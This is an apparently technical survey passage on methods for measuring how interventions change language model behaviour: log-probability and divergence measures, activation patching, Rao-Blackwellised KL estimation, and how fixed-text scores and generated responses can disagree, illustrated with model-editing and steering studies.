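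Anthropic's recent models no longer support prefilling, in which a request includes the start of the reply. Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), a software company's release note, dates the change to Claude 4.6, and Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* confirms that those two models return an error if a request includes a prefill. Anthropic's interface for programs written to work with OpenAI's models ignores requests for log-probabilities, according to *OpenAI SDK compatibility (beta)*.

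Google, by contrast, added log-probabilities for Gemini models on Vertex AI, its cloud service, as Dong (2025) announced in *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*. A developer later posted an error message, in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, stating that the preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro don't support them. Another user, J_Kvt, reported in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* that Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned them but 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash did not. These are users' reports, and Google could restore the feature.

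Testing a prompt edit on one of the restricted models usually requires sampling rollouts. Log-probabilities would be available from a related model with reasoning turned off, but the result would be for that model without reasoning, and the edit might have a different effect on a model that reasons first.

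## Comparing next-token distributions

Fixed-continuation scoring uses only the supplied token's probability at each position. An experimenter can instead compare the whole next-token distribution with and without the intervention. At a single position, this also avoids sampling noise. But the difference between two distributions can be reduced to one number in several ways, and the same intervention can have a large effect by one measure and a small effect by another.

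### Six measures of one change

Suppose a model is given the prompt "The Colosseum is in" and has only four possible next words. An intervention adds 3 to the logit of "Paris" and leaves the other logits unchanged.

| Next word | Baseline probability | Probability with the intervention |
|---|---|---|
| "Rome" | 0.900 | 0.883 |
| "Italy" | 0.070 | 0.069 |
| "the" | 0.029 | 0.028 |
| "Paris" | 0.001 | 0.020 |

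Here are six ways to measure the change:

- The probability of "Paris" rises by 0.019, or 1.9 percentage points.
- The log-probability of "Paris" rises from −6.91 to −3.93, a gain of 2.98 nats, because the word has become about 20 times as likely.
- The logit difference is the logit of one token minus the logit of another. For "Paris" minus "Rome", it rises from −6.80 to −3.80, a gain of exactly 3.
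- The rank of "Paris" is fourth in both conditions, so it doesn't change.
- The KL divergence is KL(p₁ ‖ p₀) = Σ p₁(v) · log[p₁(v)/p₀(v)], summed over every token v in the vocabulary. It comes to 0.040 nats. Swapping p₁ and p₀ gives 0.016 nats.
- The Jensen-Shannon divergence takes the average of the two distributions, computes the KL divergence of each one from that average, and averages the two results. With base-2 logarithms it lies between 0, for equal distributions, and 1, for distributions with no token in common. Here it is 0.0075 bits.

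The intervention greatly increased the logit of "Paris", which started with a low probability. Logit difference measures the size of this effect, while probability measures how much it changes the text a user would see. If "Paris" had started at 20%, the same logit increase would have raised its probability to 83%.

For the first four measures, the experimenter has to choose a token of interest, and the logit difference also needs a second token for comparison. KL and Jensen-Shannon divergence don't require choosing a token, but they don't show which token gained probability.

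### Activation patching

The choice of measure matters a great deal in activation patching, which researchers use to find the parts of a network that produce an answer. It takes three runs:

1. Run the model on a clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and store its activations.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, such as "The Colosseum is in".
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but replace the activation of one component with the stored one.

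Run 2 is the baseline and run 3 is the intervention. If "Paris" is more likely in run 3, the component carries information that helps produce that answer. Researchers repeat this for every component and compare the effects.

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, tested how much activation patching results depend on the measure. Earlier research had suggested that GPT-2 XL retrieves a fact mainly while processing the last token of the subject, such as the end of "Eiffel Tower". Zhang and Nanda patched five neighbouring layers at a time on 145 pairs of factual prompts, then divided the total effect at the subject's last token by the total effect at its middle tokens.

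| How they corrupted the prompt | Ratio by probability | Ratio by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping the subject for a similar one | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Adding random noise to the subject | 1.74 | 0.77 |

With swapped subjects, the last token looks more than four times as important as the middle ones by probability, but only slightly more important by logit difference. With added noise, the two measures rank the positions differently. Random token choice can't explain these gaps, because both measures come from the same runs.

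A likely reason is that changes in probability exaggerate large pushes relative to small ones when a token starts out unlikely. In the four-word example, adding 1 to the logit of "Paris" would raise its probability by 0.17 percentage points, and adding 3 would raise it by 1.9. The larger push is three times the smaller one in logits but raises the probability eleven times as much.

### Components that work against the answer

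A component's effect can also go completely undetected when it is measured in probability. Given "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", GPT-2 small usually continues with "Mary". Earlier work had identified two attention heads (components that move information between positions) that make the correct name less likely. Zhang and Nanda checked whether patching would find them, counting a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average.

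Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" corrupted the prompt and lowered the average probability of the original answer to 0.03. Since a probability can't fall below zero, no patch could lower that average by more than 0.03, and a head needed an effect below −0.027 to count as detected. One of the two heads scored −0.022, so it was not detected. Both heads were detected using logit difference, which has no lower limit.

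When Zhang and Nanda replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the original answer had a probability of only 0.0005. They then missed both heads when they measured probability, but still found them when they measured logit difference. They therefore advise against using probability for this kind of search. Like logit difference, log-probability has no lower limit, so it would avoid this particular problem.

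### Choosing between the measures

Running the model is most of the work in a patching experiment, and computing another measure adds little, so Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) recommend computing several in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. When the measures disagree, they trust logit difference most, because a network adds up the outputs of its components and the logits are a roughly linear function of this sum. A component that adds 1 to a logit difference therefore does so whatever the starting point. The effect on a probability depends on the starting point, and they note that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40. Comparing the logits of "Mary" and "John" also cancels the effect of any component that makes all names more likely.

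They also list weaknesses of the other measures. Log-probability barely rises once the model is nearly certain of the answer. Rank and accuracy, like greedy scores, stay the same unless the intervention changes the order of the tokens. These two measures are more useful for confirming that a set of components is sufficient than for finding the components.

Logit difference shares the weakness of log-odds, so a patch that damages the model can look like a success. Suppose a patch made all 50,000 tokens in a vocabulary equally likely. The logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome" would rise from −6.8 to 0, more than twice the effect of the real push. But the probability of "Paris" would fall from 0.1% to 0.002%. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking the two answers separately.

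KL divergence would also show the damage. If the clean run gives the same probabilities as the corrupted run but with "Paris" and "Rome" swapped, the clean run's divergence is 6.1 nats from the corrupted run and 10.4 nats from the damaged run, so the patch has moved the output further from the clean run.

Later studies mostly support this advice. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026), which traces how steering vectors cause refusals, compares logit difference with a "directional" KL measure. This measure is the output's distance from the corrupted run minus its distance from the clean run, so a change that moves the output away from both scores lower. The two measures performed similarly, and the study kept logit difference. In *Weight Patching* (2026), maps of the important components in Llama-3.1-8B looked nearly identical whether the measure was KL divergence or the similarity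 of internal activations. That check covers one task and compares the maps by eye.

Other studies adapt the measure to their question. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) compares the change in the correct option's logit with the change in the average logit of all four options, because a component can favour the correct option by lowering the logits of the wrong ones. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) examines how a number in the prompt pulls a model's estimate towards it. It uses a logit difference to trace the components involved, the expected value to find the direction of the shift, and total variation distance to measure its overall size.

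Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, moved an early activation away from its normal value in small steps. They measured the effect as the distance between final-layer activations, because plots of KL divergence tended to hide the range in which small changes had little effect.

### From one position to a whole response

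The KL divergence between two distributions of complete responses has the same form:

KL(p₁ ‖ p₀) = Σ p₁(y | x) · log[p₁(y | x)/p₀(y | x)]

The sum now runs over every possible response y, and there are too many to list. The usual solution is to sample rollouts from the model with the intervention, calculate log p₁(y | x) − log p₀(y | x) for each one, and average the results. This estimate is unbiased, and it takes little compute because, as *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) points out, each position needs only one probability from the other model.

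But the estimate is noisy. Suppose every token is a choice between two words, with probabilities of 50% and 50% in the baseline and 60% and 40% with the intervention, regardless of the earlier text. The log-ratio for a token is +0.18 if the model picks the word the intervention favours and −0.22 if it picks the other. The log-ratios average 0.020 nats, with a standard deviation of 0.20, ten times the average.

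Over 200 tokens the true KL divergence is 4.0 nats, and an estimate from one rollout has a standard deviation of 2.8. About one rollout in twelve gives a negative estimate, although a KL divergence is never negative. This happens when the model with the intervention produces a response that the baseline was more likely to produce than it was.

### Summing out the next token

Much of this noise is avoidable, because the program already has every token's probability at each position. It can calculate the average log-ratio over all possible next tokens exactly, instead of using only the token that the model happened to draw. This relies on the chain rule for KL divergence:

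KL(p₁ ‖ p₀) = average over rollouts y from p₁ of Σₜ KL(p₁(· | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) ‖ p₀(· | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁))

Each term on the right compares two next-token distributions at one position. The procedure is:

1. Sample a rollout from the model with the intervention.
2. Run both conditions over that rollout and obtain the full next-token distribution at every position.
3. Calculate the exact KL divergence at each position.
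4. Add these up, then average the totals over rollouts.

Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) introduced this as a Rao-Blackwellised estimator in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*. The name refers to the Rao-Blackwell theorem, by which replacing a random quantity with its average, given part of the data, never increases the variance. They prove that the estimate is unbiased and that its variance is at most that of the plain log-ratio. The estimate also can't be negative, because every term in the sum is zero or more.

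In the two-word example, every position contributes 0.020 nats, so the estimate has no variance and a single rollout gives the right answer. With real models, the estimate still has some variance because the next-token distributions depend on the earlier text, which is random.

Amini and colleagues measured the gain on a version of GPT-2 that they had fine-tuned to write positive film reviews. They compared the fine-tuned model with the model before this fine-tuning, using 512 prompts and 4,000 rollouts per prompt. The table shows the estimated divergence, averaged over prompts, and its standard deviation.

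| Estimator | 1 rollout per prompt | 5 rollouts | 10 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain log-ratio | 6.76 ± 0.16 | 6.76 ± 0.07 | 6.76 ± 0.05 |
| Log-ratio with a correction term | 6.28 ± 2.54 | 6.28 ± 1.13 | 6.28 ± 0.79 |
| Rao-Blackwellised | 6.76 ± 0.11 | 6.76 ± 0.05 | 6.76 ± 0.03 |

The Rao-Blackwellised estimator cut the variance by about half, so it needed about half as many rollouts for the same precision. The correction term in the middle row is p₀(y)/p₁(y) − 1, which averages to zero and makes every estimate non-negative. Reinforcement learning software commonly uses this term, but adding it here made the estimates far worse. Negative reviews had become very rare after fine-tuning but were still fairly likely under the original model, so the ratio was enormous whenever one appeared. Giving the term its best weight instead of 1 removed the problem but did not meaningfully improve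 on the plain log-ratio.

The extra arithmetic is small compared with running the model, but the distributions can take up a lot of storage. Llama 3.1 has 128,256 tokens in its vocabulary, so saving every probability for one 200-token rollout takes about 100 megabytes. *KDRL* (2025), which trains a small model to imitate a larger one, keeps only the larger model's most likely tokens and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. This changes the quantity being estimated. If an experimenter had kept only the baseline's top three words in the Colosseum example, "Paris" would have been excluded and the measured divergence would have been zero.

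Rounding matters when an intervention is very mild. If two words have probabilities of 0.5 each and the intervention changes them to 0.5001 and 0.4999, the KL divergence is the sum of one term near +0.0001 and another near −0.0001. These nearly cancel, leaving 0.00000002 nats, and rounding errors in 32-bit arithmetic can be that large. *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (Amos, 2026) gives formulas that avoid the cancellation by adding only non-negative terms. The formulas still fail in some cases, and many are suitable only for nearly equal distributions.

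*Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) compares models without generating text. It scores a shared set of prompts and responses with both models and approximates the KL divergence as half the variance of the log-ratios. This works when the distributions are close. In the two-word example, it gives 0.0197 nats on the changed model's own text, against a true value of 0.0201. On text that neither model would write, however, it measures how their probabilities for that text differ, which may be only weakly related to how their own responses differ.

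### What each direction weights

KL(p₁ ‖ p₀) weights each response by its probability under the intervention, so it is most sensitive to behaviour the intervention added, whereas KL(p₀ ‖ p₁) weights each response by its baseline probability and is most sensitive to behaviour the intervention removed.

Suppose a model's first token is either "Sorry" or "Sure":

| Change in the probability of "Sorry" | KL(p₁ ‖ p₀) | KL(p₀ ‖ p₁) | Jensen-Shannon divergence |
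|---|---|---|---|
| From 0.1% to 50% | 2.76 nats | 0.69 nats | 0.31 bits |
| From 50% to 0.1% | 0.69 nats | 2.76 nats | 0.31 bits |

Jensen-Shannon divergence is the same in both rows because it is symmetric in the two distributions. It also stays finite when one condition gives a token zero probability, which can happen when the sampler discards unlikely tokens. KL divergence can become infinite in that case.

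Papers often call the two directions "forward" and "reverse". In Amos's definitions, the forward direction puts the fixed reference distribution first, so KL(p₁ ‖ p₀) is the reverse KL if the baseline is the reference. Stating which distribution supplies the weights is safer, since that distribution also determines which condition the rollouts must come from.

Some studies estimate the KL divergence in one direction without presenting the result as one. In *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias*, Cohen, Samanta and colleagues (2026) adapted Llama 3.1 8B by adding a fixed number to each token's logit at every step, which raised its accuracy on a set of maths problems from 30.3% to 33.1%. To see how this changed the model's output, they generated rollouts with the changed model, calculated the log-ratio of every generated token, and averaged these separately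 for each distinct token.

The average was positive for only 137 tokens and negative for 5,602, but the average over all positions, regardless of token, estimates KL(p₁ ‖ p₀) per token, which can't be negative. If the rollouts are ordinary samples, the 137 promoted tokens must therefore appear often enough, or have risen enough in probability, to outweigh the rest.

### A large divergence from a change of style

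Many of the tokens that Cohen and colleagues identified are about presentation. The promoted tokens include layout symbols and the end-of-text marker, while the suppressed tokens include "Furthermore" and "Explanation". This raises the question of how to interpret a large KL divergence when an intervention changes only style.

Suppose a response contains ten places where the model can write either "it's" or "it is". The baseline writes "it's" 90% of the time, and an instruction to be formal reduces this to 10% without affecting the answers. Each choice contributes 1.76 nats, so the KL divergence is 17.6 nats. Now suppose another intervention doesn't change the style but lowers the chance of the right answer from 90% to 50%, with one wrong answer as the only alternative. Its KL divergence is 0.51 nats, so the style change has a divergence 34 times as large even though it doesn't affect the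 answers.

KL divergence is correct in both cases, since the formal instruction did change the text more, but it doesn't measure the difference in expected score. A small divergence does limit that difference. For scores between 0 and 1, the difference is at most √(KL/2), with KL in nats and taken over the whole response. A divergence of 0.0002 nats therefore allows a change of at most 1 percentage point. At 17.6 nats the limit is above 1, so it doesn't exclude any possible change in score.

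Ordinary fine-tuning produces divergences far too large for this limit to be useful. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) compares 66 fine-tuned models with their base models and finds a median divergence of 0.40 bits per byte, which would be 400 bits for a 1,000-byte response. The median was 0.95 bits per byte for random pairs of models of the same type and 2.2 for pairs of different types. These figures help in judging whether a divergence is unusually large, but not whether the change was good or bad.

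*Displacement Is Not Direction* (Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh et al., 2026) tested how well KL divergence predicts a model's quality after its weights are compressed to save memory. Across 28 versions of one Qwen model, compressed in different ways, those that diverged more from the original tended to score lower on benchmarks, with a rank correlation of −0.72. Among the 17 versions closest to the original, the correlation was 0.00.

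They explain this by splitting the change in score into two parts:

change in score = V · (2f − 1)/N

N is the number of questions, V is the number that exactly one of the two models answered correctly, and f is the share of those V questions that the compressed model answered correctly. If N is 1,000 and V is 100, the score rises by 2 points when f is 0.6, falls by 2 points when f is 0.4, and stays the same when f is 0.5. Among the 17 closest versions, KL divergence had a correlation of 0.94 with V, but its relationship with f was weak and depended on the task.

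Nikolić and colleagues chose the cutoff for "closest" so that the correlation with quality below it would not be significant, so the zero correlation is partly a result of that choice. The high correlation with V in the same 17 versions is better evidence, because it shows that KL divergence still tracked how many answers had changed. On a second model, the correlation with V was weaker, at 0.55 across 16 versions close to the original. When only one of two compressed versions solved a programming problem, it was the one with the lower divergence 42 to 49% of the time, no better than chance.

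Breaking a large divergence down by position can help show its cause. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) generates text with a fine-tuned model and checks how highly the base model ranked each token. Reinforcement learning on maths problems mainly shifted logical words such as "But" and "So", while training on written examples also shifted many words irrelevant to the task. However, the word alone doesn't show whether a shift matters. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) calculates the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the next-token distributions before and after reinforcement learning, and finds large shifts at only a few positions. The word "the" is among the most frequent tokens at these positions, yet the divergence is low at most of its occurrences.

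*When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (2026) deliberately measures style. It pools the tokens in a medical model's responses and uses Jensen-Shannon divergence to compare their frequencies with those in the original model's responses. Most of the shift came within the first 2 billion tokens of training. The study treats this as a sign of how quickly the surface form settles, and explicitly not as a measure of quality.

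An experimenter can exclude style by sorting responses into categories, such as right and wrong, before calculating the divergence. The divergence would then be zero for the formal instruction and still 0.51 nats for the harmful intervention. But sorting requires sampling and scoring complete responses, which reintroduces sampling noise, and the experimenter could use the same scores to estimate the difference in expected score directly. Comparing the divergence with that of a harmless paraphrase avoids scoring, but shows only whether the intervention changed the text more than rewording does.

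## When scores on fixed text and generated behaviour disagree

Scoring a supplied text avoids sampling noise, but it measures behaviour only if an intervention affects the model's scores on that text in the same way as it affects the model's own writing. This assumption can fail in at least four ways. The model may almost never write text of that kind. The supplied words may give away the answer, or put the model in a context it would not reach by itself. The model may not use the scored token to give its answer. And changes that look negligible at each position may add up over a long response.

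### Text the model almost never writes

A text can gain a lot of log-probability and still be too rare to appear in samples. If a paragraph has a probability of e⁻⁶⁰, or about 1 in 10²⁶, a gain of 10 nats raises this to only about 2 in 10²², so a billion rollouts would almost certainly not include it.

Nearly every long response is improbable word for word, so a low probability doesn't by itself make a text unsuitable. If a model's own responses average −0.6 nats per token, a typical 100-token response has a log-probability of −60. Suitability depends on how often the model writes responses of that kind. If all possible refusals of a request have a total probability of one in a million, a rise of 10 nats in that total makes refusals appear in about 2% of rollouts. If the total is 1 in 10²⁶, the same rise has no visible effect.

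A reference answer may be correct but worded differently from what a model writes. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* tested Llama 3 8B Instruct on 2,000 factual questions before any editing. A judge model found that the answers agreed with the reference on about 33% of the questions. Every token of the reference was the model's top choice on only 0.5% of those questions. The model usually stated the same fact in other words, so the probability of the reference wording is a poor measure of how often the model states the fact.

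The log-probability of unlikely text can also rise sharply when an intervention merely makes the model less certain. Suppose a text contains ten tokens that each have a baseline probability of 0.0001, and at each of those positions one other token has nearly all the remaining probability. Halving every logit, as raising the temperature from 1 to 2 does, increases the probability of each of the ten tokens to about 0.01. Together they add about 46 nats to the text's log-probability, whatever the text is about. A contrastive pair cancels this gain only if both texts are about equally unlikely under the baseline model. Continuations that the tested model didn't write, such as those GPT-4 wrote for Pres and colleagues' test of Llama 2, may contain many unlikely tokens.

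### Supplied words that give away the answer

The correct beginning of an answer can make the rest easy to predict. For example, the reference answer to a question about someone's employer might be "Massachusetts Institute of Technology". Suppose each word is one token, and the model gives "Massachusetts" a probability of 10% but finds a different first word most likely. Given "Massachusetts", it then assigns each remaining word 95%. Three of the four tokens are the model's top choice, so its token accuracy is 75%. But greedy decoding would never produce this answer, and sampling would produce it only 8.6% of the time.

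The edit-locality study found this effect on its 2,000 questions. The model's token accuracy was 40.6% on questions where its own answer agreed with the reference and 37.6% on questions where it disagreed. An edit that erased the knowledge behind the first group of answers might therefore lower token accuracy on those questions by only about 3 points. This is a rough estimate, since the two groups contain different questions.

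*The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this kind of help inflates the reported success of model editing, which changes a fact stored in a model's weights. Its test used questions that the unedited models had answered wrongly. Across three models and several editing methods, the average success rate was 95.6% with the usual scoring and 38.9% when the models answered as they would in use.

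Teacher forcing accounts for only part of that gap, because the two tests differed in four ways. Yang and colleagues varied each one on Llama 3 8B with 3,000 questions. Their results are arranged here so that each row keeps the changes from the rows above it, with scores given as percentages. FT-M fine-tunes part of the network, ROME and MEMIT alter the weights where they locate a fact, and GRACE and WISE add separate memory for the edits.

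| Test | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual scoring on a fixed answer | 100.0 | 98.5 | 96.5 | 99.8 | 90.8 |
| Prompt includes task instructions | 93.7 | 93.0 | 90.7 | 41.2 | 83.8 |
| Model continues from its own tokens | 80.0 | 85.1 | 78.6 | 3.6 | 59.2 |
| Judge marks the answer as a whole | 75.1 | 78.3 | 70.4 | 0.3 | 48.2 |
| Model decides when to stop | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 0.0 | 10.8 |

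Removing teacher forcing lowers scores by 8 to 38 points. For every method except GRACE, letting the model generate until it stops on its own causes a larger drop than removing teacher forcing does. The usual scoring cuts the response off at the length of the correct answer, which hides anything the model would have added. For instance, when Yang and colleagues asked an edited model when April Fools' Day ends at noon, it gave the expected "April 1st" and then continued "ends at noon on April 2nd".

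The order of the changes affects how much each one seems to matter. Without task instructions in the prompt, removing teacher forcing lowers scores by at most 14 points, but letting the model decide when to stop lowers them by 42 to 80. The 57-point gap between the two averages is therefore not an estimate of the effect of teacher forcing.

These percentages are the edited models' scores, but the effect of an edit is the difference from the unedited model's score. The unedited model scores close to zero when it answers freely, because the test includes only questions it had answered wrongly. It can score much higher under teacher forcing. If it scored 38%, as in the edit-locality study, an edited model's score of 96% would be a gain of 58 points. That study used a different dataset and model version, so the exact correction would differ.

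A supplied opening can also put a model in a context it rarely reaches on its own. Suppose a model refuses a request in 999 of 1,000 rollouts and begins "Here are the steps" in the other. An intervention could make it far more forthcoming after those words without making it more likely to write them. The measured change could be large, but it would affect only one rollout in a thousand. Hand-written edits to a model's reasoning raise the same problem.

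The edit-locality study measures the KL divergence between the edited and unedited models' predictions for the first token of the reply, so it doesn't need a supplied answer. But the measurement covers only that token, which may not contain the answer.

### The first token and the written answer

Many tests ask a multiple-choice question and compare the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" as the first token of the reply. If a model begins only 2% of its replies with a letter and the rest with a phrase such as "Sure, I can help", those probabilities describe only that 2%. An intervention could reverse the ranking of the letters without changing the answers in the other 98% of replies.

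Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, compared first-token answers with the answers in full responses for six chat models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families. They took the most likely option letter as the first-token answer and trained a classifier to identify the option chosen in the full response. On 414 survey questions about public issues, the two answers differed 66.2% of the time for the smallest Llama 2 model and 13.3% for the largest. Refusals caused many of the mismatches, but a considerable share had other causes.

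For the smallest Llama 2 model, the answer indicated by the first token differed from the answer in the generated text on 51.4% of MMLU questions. Yet the model's accuracy was only about 6 points apart under the two methods, at 34.9% by first token and 41.0% by text. A paired comparison uses the result on every question, so the choice of method can matter even when total scores are similar.

The prompt can also change the first token more than it changes the written answer. In one version of the prompt, Wang and colleagues included an example that ended "Answer: C". Judged by its first token, the largest Llama 2 model then answered C about 85% of the time, compared with 32.1% when the prompt only asked it to start with a letter. Its written answers were spread more evenly. If adding the example had been the intervention, the first-token score would have suggested a large change of opinion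 that did not appear in the written answers.

Shuffling the options changed the written answers less than the first-token answers for five of the six models. Some of that stability may come from refusals, because a model that refuses in every order counts as perfectly consistent. The models date from 2023 and the larger ones showed less mismatch, so the mismatch rates may not apply to current models. The problem remains whenever a model writes something before it answers, as reasoning models do by design.

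### From multiple choice to open-ended answers

In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) tested whether steering effects found with multiple-choice questions also appear in written responses. Raj applied Contrastive Activation Addition, the method Pres and colleagues had tested on Llama 2, to four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The study covered seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and hallucination.

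Each multiple-choice question had one answer that matched the behaviour and one that opposed it. The score was the matching answer's share of the two answers' total probability. Raj used one set of questions to choose the layer and strength of the steering, limiting how far accuracy could fall on three general benchmarks, and then kept these settings fixed. On new questions of the same kind, steering moved the score by an average of 0.124 in the intended direction, almost the same as the 0.125 on the questions used for selection. Steering with random vectors of equal size had almost no effect. The multiple-choice effect was therefore reproducible and specific to the steering vectors.

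Raj then tested 24 open-ended prompts for each of three behaviours, using the settings that allowed a 3-point loss of accuracy. Every model answered each prompt three times, once steered against the behaviour, once without steering, and once steered towards it. GPT-5.6 Sol rated how strongly each response showed the behaviour, from 0 to 4, without being told the model or the condition.

| Behaviour | Steered against it | No steering | Steered towards it |
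|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | about 2.08 | 1.86 | about 2.08 |

Steering changed sycophancy as intended in both directions. Steering against refusal made models refuse less, but steering towards refusal did not make them refuse more. Hallucination increased slightly in both directions, so a vector that made models choose the factual option didn't make them write more factual answers.

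The small differences could be due to chance. If the change from the baseline had a standard deviation of 1 point across prompts, the mean change over 24 prompts would have a standard error of about 0.2 points. The rises in hallucination and the small fall under steering towards refusal would then be within about one standard error of zero, while both changes in sycophancy would be more than two standard errors from zero. So the hallucination result is better evidence that the expected effect did not appear than that steering caused hallucinations.

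New questions alone don't explain that failure. When Raj applied the same hallucination vectors to 150 two-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, scores moved clearly the right way for seven of the eight combinations of model and direction. Writing an answer, unlike choosing between two, requires the model to recall the fact, and steering in either direction may disrupt that recall. At the same settings, accuracy on GSM8K's maths problems fell by 10 points on average, though the fall was statistically clear in only 14 of 56 cases.

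Some responses had not ended after 4,096 tokens, which a multiple-choice test can't detect. This happened with Llama 3.1 on 7 of 24 prompts when it was steered against refusal, and on 5 of 24 when it was steered towards hallucination. Raj removed these prompts from all three conditions for that model, so the averages leave out some of the steering's most drastic effects. If the seven missing refusal prompts were given the least favourable possible ratings, refusal would still fall by about 0.05 points, compared with 0.37 when they are left out.

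The opening of a response may also not match what follows. Asked how to avoid paying taxes, Llama 3.1 steered against refusal began by declining, then listed legal ways to pay less. A score based on the opening words would have counted this as a refusal. Raj picked the example for its contrast, so it doesn't show how common such responses are.

Raj used greedy decoding, so the results may not hold for expected scores under sampling. Raj also didn't check the judge's ratings against human ones. Even so, the results for sycophancy and hallucination differ enough to show that an intervention that works on multiple-choice questions may not have the same effect on open-ended answers.

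### Small changes that add up

If a single wrong token would spoil a 500-token solution, an intervention that raises the chance of a wrong token from 0.1% to 0.5% at each step lowers the chance of a correct solution from 61% to 8%. On a fixed correct solution, the average log-probability per token falls by only 0.004 nats, which looks negligible, but the sum over all 500 tokens falls by 2.0 nats, which matches the drop from 61% to 8%.

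But the sum covers only the supplied solution, so it doesn't show whether a model that writes a wrong token recovers or makes more mistakes. *Professor Forcing* (2016) described how small prediction errors can compound when a recurrent network, an older type of language model, generates text from its own output. The network's internal states during sampling also drifted away from those it had on supplied text.

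Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, looked for the start of such a drift in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Morise fed the model prepared text and added a steering vector at a single position. The next token came from the prepared text in one condition and from the steered model's own output in the other. Morise then used Jensen-Shannon divergence to compare the model's internal features with those typical of the target text, at four positions in each of 200 samples.

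The two conditions gave very similar results at the next step, so replacing one token had little effect on the features Morise measured. The experiment showed no sign of accumulation, but it followed the model for only one step, so it doesn't rule out accumulation over hundreds of tokens. The measurement also averaged over a four-token window that still included the steered position, which could have hidden a small difference.

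Steering throughout a response has produced much larger disagreements. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* selected its steering settings by testing how well a model could finish partly written solutions to maths problems. It took 256 solutions that had failed or run too long, cut each off after 25%, 50% or 75% of its length, and sampled two continuations from each. For one 8-billion-parameter model, the settings that scored best on this test raised the share of correct continuations from 26.6% to 66.0% but cut accuracy on whole solutions from 67.6% to 25.6%.

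This is weaker evidence that small errors accumulate than it first appears, because the continuations were also freely generated, and at up to 12,288 tokens they left plenty of room for steered errors to accumulate. The whole solutions also answered different problems, were sampled at a temperature of 0.6 instead of 1.1, and could run to 38,912 tokens. The steering vector was built by contrasting solutions that were correct within a length limit with all others, so part of its benefit may have been to help the model finish before the continuations' shorter cutoff.

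The strength of the steering probably matters as well. A second model that also received a vector 30% as long as its internal state fell from 40.4% to 13.8% on whole solutions, while the three models given vectors 5% or 10% as long changed by less than 2 points. A fairer test of accumulation would keep the problems, temperature and token limit the same and vary only how much of the solution the experimenter supplies, starting from nothing.

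### What log-probabilities reveal that answers miss

Written answers can also mislead. Hu and Levy (2023) and Kauf and co-authors (2024) found that log-probabilities can reveal knowledge that a model doesn't show when prompted for it. According to Wang and colleagues, Hu and Levy caution against replacing probability measurements with prompts for tasks that are easy to express as a comparison of probabilities.

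A model passes a probability test on the sentences "The nurse opened the window" and "The window opened the nurse" if it gives the first one the higher probability. A prompt that asks which sentence makes more sense also requires the model to understand the question, compare two quoted sentences and reply in the right format. A model could fail at any of these steps even if it reliably gives sensible sentences the higher probability.

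Refusals create a similar gap. In Wang and colleagues' study, the smallest Llama 2 model refused every MMLU question about moral scenarios, so its written answers scored zero. Its first-token probabilities still ranked the options, and its score by that method was much higher. A researcher who wanted to know what users would see needed the written answers, but the probabilities were more relevant to whether the model could tell right answers from wrong ones.

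The disagreement over log-probabilities and prompts is therefore partly about two different quantities. Linguists distinguish competence, what a speaker knows of a language, from performance, what the speaker says. An intervention can change either one without the other. If fine-tuning teaches a model to refuse questions about a chemical, its rate of useful answers may fall to zero while the correct formula remains as likely as before once an answer has begun. Rollouts would show the change in behaviour, but fixed-continuation scoring would be needed to show that the model still had the information.

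Log-probabilities don't always measure competence, though. The 37.6% token accuracy on questions the model had answered differently came partly from words that usually occur together. Comparing sentences made of the same words removes much of this effect, so the nurse example is more convincing than the score of a single reference answer. Prompting the model for an answer can also underestimate its competence if it misreads the instructions.

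Sometimes the probabilities on supplied text are what the researcher needs. The steered model that did badly on whole solutions was still a useful teacher in *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation*. Training on its probabilities raised the student's accuracy from 67.6% to 71.9%. A researcher who judged the teacher by its whole solutions would have rejected it.

### Checks on a fixed-text score

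When a claim is about behaviour, a researcher can check whether an effect measured on supplied text also appears in text the model writes. The researcher samples responses with and without the intervention, sorts them by whether they show the behaviour, and computes log p₁(y | x) − log p₀(y | x) for each one. Suppose an intervention favours polite text over rude text by 3 nats on continuations written by another model, but by only 0.1 nats on the model's own responses. The 3-nat figure then mostly describes text that the model doesn't write.

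Without sorting the responses, the averages would only estimate how far the two distributions differ, not whether the model became more polite. Sampling under both conditions covers responses that are common under only one of them. Even after sorting, converting the gap in nats into a change in how often the behaviour occurs requires importance weights.

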